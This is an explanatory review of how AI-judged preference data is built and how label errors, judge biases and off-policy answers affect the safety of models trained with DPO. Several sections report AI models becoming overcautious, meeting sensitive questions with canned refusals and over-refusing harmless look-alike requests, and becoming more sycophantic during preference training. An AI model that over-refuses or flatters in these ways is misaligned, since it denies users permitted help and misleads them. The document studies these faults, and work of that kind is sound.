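# Faults in AI-Generated Preference Data and Their Effect on Model Safety

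## How AI-labelled preference data is made and used

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, and much of this later training relies on comparisons. The developer obtains two answers to a prompt and has one marked as better (*chosen*) and the other as worse (*rejected*). The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair. Until 2022, paid human raters did most of the marking. Since then, developers have increasingly used another language model, called an AI judge. The model trained on the pairs, here called the target model, learns partly from them which requests to refuse and how, so faults in the data can cause safety faults in the model.

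### From prompt to preference pair

LLM-jp, a Japanese group that develops open models, describes a current pipeline in its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). The group drew most of its prompts at random from its data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers, and added one new set of safety prompts. The SFT model wrote four answers to each prompt. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b acted as the judge, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness on most prompts and from 1 to 5 for safety on the safety set. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.

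The group then filtered the pairs. It kept a helpfulness pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, and a safety pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and the gap was at least 1 point. It also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, because the model might otherwise have learned little except to write longer answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this left 154,561 pairs, of which 1,193 (less than 1%) came from the safety set. A fault that is barely noticeable in the whole dataset could therefore affect most of the pairs that bear directly on safety.

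### Where the practice came from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The model first criticised and revised its own answers and learned from the revisions. It then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. A second model received the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to pick the less harmful answer. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. Human raters still supplied the 135,296 labels for helpfulness.

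Bai and colleagues called the approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. One reason for using it was lower cost. Another was that a developer can change the objective by rewriting a principle instead of hiring raters again. An outsider can also read a short list of principles, which would be impractical with tens of thousands of individual judgements. Finally, they expected that people would one day need AI help to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

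That experiment had not directly compared AI labels with human ones, so it was still unclear whether AI labels could replace them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reported a direct comparison done at Google. Human evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless when the model had trained on AI labels, 76% when it had trained on human labels, and 64% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two kinds of label performed about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

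That result helps to explain why the method spread, though some of its apparent success came from using a stronger model for the preference labels than for the example answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noted that popular open pipelines took the answers from GPT-3.5 and the labels from GPT-4. Models they fine-tuned directly on GPT-4's answers matched or beat those trained with the full AI-feedback pipeline.

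Developers have continued to use AI-labelled preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open American model whose developers used GPT-4.1 to judge part of its preference data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Swiss project Apertus kept 245,898 prompts from a public preference dataset, discarded the original answers and labels, and had Qwen models judge new answers. Anthropic writes in its announcement of a new constitution for its model Claude that Claude ranks possible responses for use in training future versions.

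### Reward models and the DPO loss

Two main routes lead from a set of pairs to a trained model. The older one goes through a reward model, a language model that has a single number as its output. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)*. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *y_w* is the chosen answer, *y_l* is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. Once the reward model is ready, the target model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of distillation, the copying of one model's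 behaviour into another. The copy will include the judge's mistakes, and it will apply them to answers that the judge never scored.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model. For any reward, the best target model under that penalty has a known formula. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the target model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

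$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)$$

Here *D* is the dataset, 𝔼 is the average over its pairs, and π_θ(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the target model, with current parameters θ, writes answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the target model from before this stage, so Δ_w and Δ_l measure how far training has moved the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The strength parameter β comes from the penalty on straying from the reference model. When β is larger, a smaller movement has the same effect on the loss. The expression inside σ is the margin.

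Apertus's online DPO stage uses β = 0.1. If the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the reference model and the rejected answer's has fallen by 3, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47. If both have fallen, the chosen answer's by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5, and the loss is the same.

| Situation | Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
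|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both down | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| As in the second row, but with the label swapped | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The loss depends only on the difference. In the third row, the target model has become about seven times less likely to write the answer that the judge labelled better, yet the loss is as low as in the second row. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may not appear in the data. Researchers call this fall in the probability of the chosen answers "likelihood displacement".

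The last row shows the effect of a wrong label. Rafailov and colleagues point out that DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's current probabilities contradict its label. The weight is 0.38 in the second row and 0.62 with the label swapped. So if a model has already learned to favour the safe answer, a pair that wrongly marks the harmful answer as chosen gets about 1.6 times the weight it would get with the correct label.

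### On-policy and off-policy data

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. Preference data is on-policy when the target model wrote the answers itself, and off-policy when another model or a person wrote them. For example, the answers that LLM-jp's 8-billion-parameter model wrote are on-policy for that model and off-policy for every other. As training changes the target model, its earlier answers become less typical of it, so the data becomes less on-policy and a reward model fitted to it becomes outdated.

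The derivation of DPO assumes that the reference model could plausibly have written the answers in each pair. This does not hold for the public datasets that many developers prefer to reuse. For such datasets, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings its outputs closer to those in the dataset.

*Apertus 1.5* shows how much the source of the answers matters. The developers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. One used a fixed, off-policy dataset of answers from 24 models. The other used an online version of DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers for every batch and a judge scores them immediately. The online version raised the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1, while the fixed dataset left it at 80.0. The two set-ups also used different judges, so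 the source of the answers may not account for the whole gap. On the 70-billion-parameter model, on-policy training alone led to short, brittle answers, and the developers put a stage of off-policy training before it.

Safety data involves a similar choice about where the refusals come from. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two schemes. The first used a human-written refusal as the chosen answer. The second, which the developers adopted, used a system prompt to get the target model to generate its own refusal.

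### Where faults enter

A fault can enter through the label, through the source of the answers, or through the taste of the judge.

A label is faulty when it contradicts the preference that the developer meant to record. Sometimes the judge errs, especially on close calls. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label pairs of summaries and found that it was less accurate on pairs about which human raters had felt less sure. A rater can also produce faulty labels by correctly following a bad instruction. In work before Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer. They often chose evasive answers, which are harmless, and the resulting model tended to meet sensitive questions with canned lines like "I can't answer that". An AI judge given the same instruction could repeat the mistake across a whole dataset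 in an afternoon.

The source of the answers can make a model less safe even when every label is right. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built safety pairs in which GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer and the target model wrote the rejected one. GPT-4o's answers may well have been better, but models trained on these pairs complied with harmful requests far more often than models trained on pairs made entirely of their own answers. On general prompts, the same ways of building pairs made almost no difference to ordinary benchmark scores, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

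An AI judge's taste is a consistent preference for some feature that the developer did not ask for. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel as a dataset grows, a taste tilts many labels in the same direction. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model too long on their AI-labelled data. It began to respond to hostile prompts by scolding users too harshly or by giving stock reassurance, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to steer the judge away from accusatory answers seemed to help.

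The Olmo 3 team found that its GPT judge tended to favour longer answers, which could work against short refusals of dangerous prompts. The team also built pairs without a judge, by always choosing a large model's answer over a small model's, but these tended to favour longer answers too, so removing the judge does not solve the problem. The fixed rule also seems to have done worse than the judge on at least one other trait, sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the smaller Olmo 3 model agrees with users merely to please them more than doubled during the DPO stage. The rate ended lower after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone than after training on the rule-based pairs alone.

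### Measuring safety

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Wang and colleagues sent each model 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success for the attacker, so a model whose scores fell from 5 to 4 would have looked much safer.

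Other researchers define a successful attack differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 studies and also applies several evaluators to identical outputs. One evaluator uses a widely used list of phrases and counts an attack as a failure if the answer contains any of them. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "never" and "is not". Full instructions for a weapon would therefore count as a refusal if they included a warning such as "never skip a step". Attack success rates from two studies are comparable only if both studies scored answers in the same way.

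The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. On harmful requests, it often falls as the attack success rate rises, but the two need not add up to 100%, because a model can also reply vaguely and harmlessly, or apologise and then comply. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

A model can easily improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other. For example, a model might answer 30 of 100 harmful requests and refuse 5 of 100 harmless look-alikes. After training on pairs in which a refusal always wins, it might answer 5 of the harmful requests and refuse 40 of the look-alikes. Its attack success rate would be six times lower, but its over-refusal rate would be eight times higher. The DPO loss does not prevent this unless the dataset also contains look-alikes with a helpful answer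 marked as chosen. Training for helpfulness alone can cause the opposite problem. Bai and colleagues' helpful-only model became more harmful as training continued.

Making a model less harmful does not always make it more evasive. In one comparison, a model trained with AI labels for harm was less harmful than one trained with human labels, and it was almost never evasive. Checking whether a model has achieved both requires separate figures for each. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) notes that the Apertus developers tested for over-refusal alongside HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Their headline result for preference training was a safety gain of 3.9 points for the smaller model and 5.4 for the larger, but this result alone does not show whether the models complied with fewer harmful requests or refused fewer harmless ones.

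## UltraFeedback and what its labels reward

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of prompts, each with four AI-written answers and GPT-4's ratings of them. A group based mainly at Tsinghua University released it in 2023. Few developers of open models could afford much human preference data at the time, and many adopted UltraFeedback. The chat model Zephyr-7B-β was trained on a version of it, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) included part of it in the preference data for its Tülu 3 models. Faults in the labels could therefore have affected many models.

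### How the dataset was built

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes its 63,967 prompts from six existing collections. It draws 20,000 from ShareGPT, which collects users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each from the instruction sets UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. Much of the rest comes from FLAN, which covers standard language tasks. It also includes every question in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) later used a Llama model to sort the prompts by type. About 49% were requests for information, 13% concerned code and 4% were mathematics.

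For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. A small and a large model from one family tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality, so a model trained on the ratings should be less likely to learn style as a proxy for quality. Almost any model trained on the dataset learns from answers that other models wrote (off-policy data), which can itself affect safety.

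GPT-4 then rated the 255,864 answers, reading all four answers to a prompt together. It scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each rating. Truthfulness here means agreement with the facts, while honesty means admitting uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer on its own, wrote a critique and gave the answer a single overall score.

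None of the four ratings measures safety. Cui and colleagues write that they did not intentionally add safety-oriented conversations, and warn that models trained on the data could still behave badly when a user tries to provoke them.

The group tested how well GPT-4's judgement matched human opinion by asking three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and the rest from other test sets. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would have scored about 33%. The students agreed with each other slightly less often, 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as another student on comparisons where people often disagree.

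### From sixteen ratings to one label

Each prompt comes with sixteen ratings and four overall scores, but DPO needs only a chosen answer and a rejected one. The usual conversion, called binarization, marks the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picks one of the other three at random as rejected. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that this produces 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

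"Best-scoring" can mean the highest average of the four ratings or the highest overall score, and published descriptions of the binarized data differ on which decides the winner. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the overall score does, while Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, report that the average does. The names are also confusing, because Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, defines "overall-rating" in its *UltraFeedback* guide as the average of the four aspects.

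The choice matters whenever an answer is strong in some respects and weak in others. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps and whether it is safe to reheat twice. The ratings below are invented, and the overall score is out of 10.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full and confident, with one factual error | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | 8 |
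| B: accurate and open about doubt, but brief | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 7 |
| C: vague | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 6 |
| D: mostly off the point | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | 3 |

The average makes B the chosen answer, while the overall score makes A the chosen answer. Because the rejected answer is picked at random, the averaging rule has a one-in-three chance of producing the pair "B over A", and the overall-score rule has the same chance of producing the reverse. A plain average is not neutral either, since A would win by 4.2 to 4.0 if helpfulness counted twice.

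GPT-4's overall score can differ from the average of its ratings for each quality because nothing specifies how much each quality should count. GPT-4 also gives the overall score without seeing the competing answers, so its standard may change from one answer to the next. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averages and another on the overall scores, added the same other datasets to both, and tested them on four sets of human comparisons. The model trained on averages predicted the human choice 71.0% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 69.9%. About three-quarters of the gap came from one set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. These results slightly favor averaging, but two scoring rules with similar accuracy can still disagree on many prompts.

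Whichever rule a developer uses, binarization discards most of what GPT-4 recorded. In the example, B beats A by a quarter of a point and D by 1.75 points, but the DPO loss treats both preferences as equally strong. The label "B over A" also omits that B scored higher on accuracy and lower on helpfulness, so a model trained on it may simply learn to write shorter answers. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 comparison pairs in the full dataset, and the binarized version keeps fewer than a fifth as many.

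### Copied test questions and unreliable labels

The best-known error came from including TruthfulQA. A developer who trains a model on UltraFeedback and then reports its TruthfulQA score is testing the model on questions it has already seen. The labels may also reveal something about the answers, because Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA partly for its reference answers, which helped GPT-4 judge honesty. They checked their prompts for overlap with three other test sets, but not with TruthfulQA.

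In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a later discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user called YodelJudo credited Ai2 with exposing the problem and asked whether a model trained on the binarized data had inherited it. YodelJudo also pointed to two cleaned versions of the dataset, one from Ai2 and one from Argilla.

Ai2's later data looks much less contaminated. *SmolTulu* (2024) reports a contamination rate of 0.61% for TruthfulQA in the Tülu 3 preference mix. That is about five questions if the rate is a share of the test's 817. The mix draws on UltraFeedback, so Ai2 had probably removed nearly all of the copied questions.

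It is hard to say how much the leak inflated results. When Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 50.3. Training the same model on a dataset of only programming problems raised the score more, to 56.2. A Qwen model scored higher after UltraFeedback (54.0) than after the programming data (52.1). A higher score is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorised the test.

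Deleting the copied questions makes the test usable again, but it doesn't change the labels on the other prompts. Some of those labels are arbitrary because, as Djuhera and colleagues note, GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers in a pair the same score. A developer who has the scores can drop these ties, but one who downloads only the chosen and rejected answers cannot find them.

The same researchers looked for doubtful labels in five open preference datasets by scoring every answer with a reward model called FsfairX. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answer got the higher score in about three-quarters of pairs. That figure may be too high, because FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback. The remaining pairs are not all errors, since the students often disagreed with one another. But Djuhera and colleagues found that removing such pairs could help a little. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with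 human labels, keeping only the pairs in which FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher raised average benchmark scores by 0.72 points for the Llama model and 0.37 for the Qwen model.

They used the same check, along with filters for prompt quality and task type, to build a mixture of about 190,000 pairs called UltraMix. Both models scored about two points higher when trained on UltraMix than on the best of the five original datasets. Only 4.4% of its pairs came directly from UltraFeedback, although its largest source, the Tülu mix, overlaps with UltraFeedback. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction-following, and none measured how a model handles harmful requests. This kind of filter removes pairs on which GPT-4 and the reward model disagree, so any bias the two share will remain in the data.

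### Length and format in chosen and rejected answers

Zhang and colleagues looked for such biases by counting surface features in the chosen and rejected answers of several datasets. Each table cell gives the figure for chosen answers first, then the figure for rejected answers. The last three columns show the percentage of answers with the feature.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Average words | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
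|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, binarized | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 3.2 / 2.3 | 10.9 / 11.7 |
| Mixed public collection | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.4 / 15.9 | 2.2 / 1.9 | 5.6 / 5.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human users | 192 / 160 | 18.5 / 15.8 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 7.3 / 6.5 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 10.1 / 9.1 |

The mixed collection holds 700,000 pairs. It combines UltraFeedback and several other datasets with HelpSteer, which has human ratings of helpfulness and related qualities, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety. Its averages therefore cannot be treated as results for HelpSteer or PKU-SafeRLHF alone.

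Chosen answers in UltraFeedback are about 13% longer than rejected ones. The gap is 20% in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from anonymous models, and 36% in AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gives a single overall judgment. It is less than 2% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dataset, where *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

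These counts alone cannot distinguish a preference for long answers from cases where a good answer needs more words, so Zhang and colleagues also built pairs that differed in only one feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of cases, the one with a link in 87.3% and the one with a list in 75.8%. The gaps in UltraFeedback are small compared with these preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking for four specific ratings kept GPT-4 focused on content. The deliberate mix of model sizes may also have helped.

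The counts also don't reliably predict what a model learns from the data. Zhang and colleagues used Zephyr, trained on binarized UltraFeedback, to score the same matched pairs. It favoured the version with exclamation marks 72% of the time, though these are slightly less common in UltraFeedback's chosen answers than in its rejected ones. It favoured the version with bold text only 37.5% of the time.

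### Do the labels trade safety for helpfulness?

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with reward models to test whether the labels record general quality or one particular ranking of values. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose model trained without UltraFeedback, matched the label on 73.0% of pairs. ArmoRM, which combines separate scores for several attributes, matched it on 74.6%. ArmoRM's safety score alone matched it on only 45.2%, below the 50% expected by chance.

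In the study's interpretation, the labels favour helpfulness over safety when the two conflict. This is plausible given how the dataset was built. A complete answer to a dangerous request can earn top marks for instruction-following and helpfulness, while a refusal may score poorly on both, and there is no safety rating to offset the difference.

But the 45.2% figure is weak evidence that the labels conflict with safety, because few of the prompts raise a question of safety. Djuhera and colleagues had a model classify the contents of their five datasets and found each to be 95% to 98% safe. At that rate, a random sample of 500 pairs would contain between 10 and 25 with unsafe content. If there were 25, and the safety scorer disagreed with the label on all of them and agreed with it half the time on the other 475, overall agreement would be 47.5%. Even this extreme conflict would explain only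 about half of the shortfall from 50%, and 10 such pairs would explain about a fifth.

The rest could be luck. The study gives a p-value of 0.033, meaning that a scorer guessing at random would land this far from 50% about once in 30 tries. It could also come from how the scorer rates answers to ordinary prompts. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes the scorer's training data as questions and answers in 14 categories of potential harm, with more than half of the answers marked unsafe by people. In such data, a detailed answer may often be the harmful one and a short refusal the safe one. A scorer that learned to associate detail with harm would tend to give a worse score to the longer of two harmless answers about, say, a tax form, and UltraFeedback's chosen answers are longer on average. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Even people find such comparisons hard. The BeaverTails annotators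 agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only about 61% of the time.

Unsafe prompts make up only 2% to 5% of the binarized dataset, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 pairs. The question still matters because that is at least as many as the 1,193 safety pairs that LLM-jp used for its 8-billion-parameter model. A more direct test would score the unsafe-prompt pairs separately. If the labels favor helpfulness at the expense of safety, the safety scores should conflict with the labels far more often on these pairs than on the rest of the data. If the scorer merely gives long answers lower scores, the rates of conflict should be similar once the two groups are matched for length.

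## Relabelling human preferences with an AI teacher

UltraFeedback has almost no human labels to compare with GPT-4's, but Anthropic's HH-RLHF allows a comparison of human and AI labels. A 2025 study of nrDPO, a variant of DPO meant to tolerate wrong labels, used two Llama 3.1 models as AI judges, or "teachers", to relabel pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Out of 5,000 human labels, the 8-billion-parameter teacher reversed 2,666 and the 70-billion-parameter teacher reversed 2,693, slightly more than half in each case.

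The developers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, once on the human labels and once on each AI teacher's labels. They tested each resulting model on 2,312 other pairs and measured its preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gave a higher probability per token to the answer the human rater had chosen. The model trained on human labels scored 64.8%. The models trained on AI labels did no better than guessing, scoring 49.4% with the smaller teacher and 47.7% with the larger. With only 2,000 AI-labelled pairs, accuracy was about 44%. With supervised fine-tuning alone, it was about 56%.

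### What 50% agreement means

Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. So will a perfect rater and a coin-tosser. Suppose the human labels are right with probability *a*, the teacher's with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. The share *A* of pairs on which they agree then satisfies

$$2A - 1 = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

If agreement is 50%, the left side of the formula is zero, so at least one of the two labellers must be guessing. The formula is symmetric between them, so it cannot be used to identify which one.

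Other evidence helps a little in explaining this result. The human labels can't all have been random, because a model trained on 5,000 of them predicted about 65% of labels it hadn't seen. Ordinary human error also looks too small to explain the result. The BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other on about 61% of harm comparisons, which by the same formula implies each was right about 73% of the time. If the HH-RLHF raters were similar, a perfect judge would have matched about 73% of their labels, but the teachers matched about 47%.

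The teachers' labelling method is a more likely cause. The developers describe it as a likelihood comparison, which suggests that the teacher's label went to the answer to which it assigned the higher probability as text. A fluent harmful answer can easily be more probable than an awkward refusal. Bai and colleagues gave their judge a written principle about harm, and Lee and colleagues found that AI labels produced a more harmless model than human labels did. The reversed half of HH-RLHF is therefore weak evidence about judges that are explicitly asked about safety.

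The AI teachers had a weak but real tendency to choose the responses that human raters had rejected. They reversed 53.3% and 53.9% of the human preferences, whereas random choice on 5,000 pairs would usually reverse between 48.6% and 51.4%. One possible reason for this tendency is that Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose evasive answers, which a language model may rate as less natural.

### How consistent human harm labels are

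We can count every reversal as the teacher's mistake only if we assume that the human labels record settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested that assumption on two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar items. The same check isn't possible on HH-RLHF because its raters seldom saw the same answer twice.

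In one of the datasets, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Some pairs of prompts meant the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings of such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same sabotage. People were better at ranking prompts that differed in seriousness. They rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in only 7.9% of cases. This is mildly reassuring for preference pairs, where people give a ranking instead of a score.

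The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings make the combined labels too permissive. The rating scale could produce part of this pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

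### Random errors weaken a preference

Wrong labels do different kinds of damage depending on whether they are random. Suppose that 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that a faulty process then flips 20% of labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

The first term counts true preferences for A that kept their label, and the second counts preferences for B that were flipped to A. Reward models and DPO use the log-odds of a preference, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because this is the gap between two answers' rewards that best fits the labels. Here the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05, so the model still learns to prefer A, but less than half as strongly.

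Random errors also make each label less informative. If they flip a fraction ε of labels, the margin by which a preference exceeds 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and the number of pairs needed to detect that preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Labels flipped | Share favouring A | Log-odds | Pairs needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
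| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

When the nrDPO developers randomly flipped human labels in the 5,000 harmlessness pairs, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 63.0% with 10% flipped, 61.0% with 20% and 58.5% with 30%. Accuracy fell less on helpfulness pairs, where it was still around 64% to 65% with 30% flipped. A developer with plenty of data can therefore tolerate a fair amount of random error.

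### Systematic errors do not average out

Suppose a judge labels every pair correctly except those about medication doses, where it always chooses the refusal. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 50 concern doses, and each of these offers a helpful answer and a refusal. Careful raters would choose the helpful answer in 40 of the 50. The judge gets those 40 wrong, so only 4% of the labels in the dataset are faulty.

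With this judge, none of the labels on doses favour the helpful answer. If the same 4% error rate had come from random mistakes, about 78% of them still would. A dataset ten times as large would contain 500 pairs on doses, all favouring refusal, and the target model would learn the mistake more firmly. The overall error rate would not reveal the problem, and neither would a test of general helpfulness with few questions about medicine.

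The opposite error, accepting unsafe answers, is more dangerous. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older model that developers often use as a judge, was about 50% accurate when it assessed the safety of answers in Arabic. It recognised only about 22% of the unsafe answers, whereas random guessing would have caught half. Preference data built on such verdicts would treat most unsafe answers as acceptable, and collecting more of it would not correct the error.

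A judge can also respond to features unrelated to harm. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 AI judges against human labels on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, and found that such superficial features affected their judgements. A judge that favours its own writing makes the same kind of error, as does a fixed labelling rule that is wrong for one type of prompt.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

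The simplest remedy changes the loss. It assumes that the developer knows the fraction ε of flipped labels and that every pair is equally likely to be flipped. Write ℓ(*y_w*, *y_l*) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and ℓ(*y_l*, *y_w*) for the loss with the label swapped. A method called rDPO, or provably robust DPO, uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

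To see why this works, let *a* be the loss under the true label and *b* the loss under the false one. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)*a* − ε*b*. With probability ε it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − ε)*b* − ε*a*. Averaged over both cases, the *b* terms cancel and the *a* terms add up to (1 − 2ε)*a*. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves *a*, the loss that clean labels would give.

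The division also magnifies chance variation in the data, by 1.7 times when 20% of labels are flipped and by 5 times at 40%. At 50% the formula is undefined. For the relabelled HH-RLHF pairs, of which 53.3% were reversed, the denominator would be about −0.07, so the formula would in effect swap every label back and magnify the result 15 times. The corrected loss also has no lower limit. The model can keep reducing it by widening the margin on a pair, so training needs some other constraint.

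The rDPO paper reported that the method withstood noisy labels better than ordinary DPO in tests on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF. Neither test measured how often a model complies with harmful requests. The method would not help with the medication judge, because 80% of the labels on one topic are wrong, but a flip rate of 4% spread over the whole dataset barely changes the loss.

### Estimating errors pair by pair

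Another family of methods tries to identify wrong labels. nrDPO does this with the help of its reference model, which in this case had some supervised fine-tuning. It multiplies the loss on each pair by three weights. The first is larger when the reference model strongly favours either answer. The second is smaller when the reference model's preference changes if it is given only the end of the prompt. The third is smaller when the two answers differ greatly in length. A stricter version, nrDPO-gated, also discards any pair whose label contradicts the reference model's preference.

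The weights alone made little difference when labels were very noisy. Discarding pairs helped more, as the preference accuracies (in per cent) for the 5,000 harmlessness pairs show.

| Source of labels | Ordinary DPO | nrDPO-gated |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 64.8 | 60.8 |
| Human raters, 30% flipped at random | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| 8-billion-parameter teacher | 49.4 | 60.1 |
| 70-billion-parameter teacher | 47.7 | 57.2 |

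A rough calculation shows how the filter could make such poor labels useful. If the human labels are counted as correct, the smaller teacher is right 47% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 56%. If their errors are independent, the labels they agree on are right about 53% of the time. The filter discards half of the data and raises the accuracy of the rest from just below chance to just above it, which is enough to reverse the direction of training. When the labels are good, the same filter discards many correct ones, and accuracy falls.

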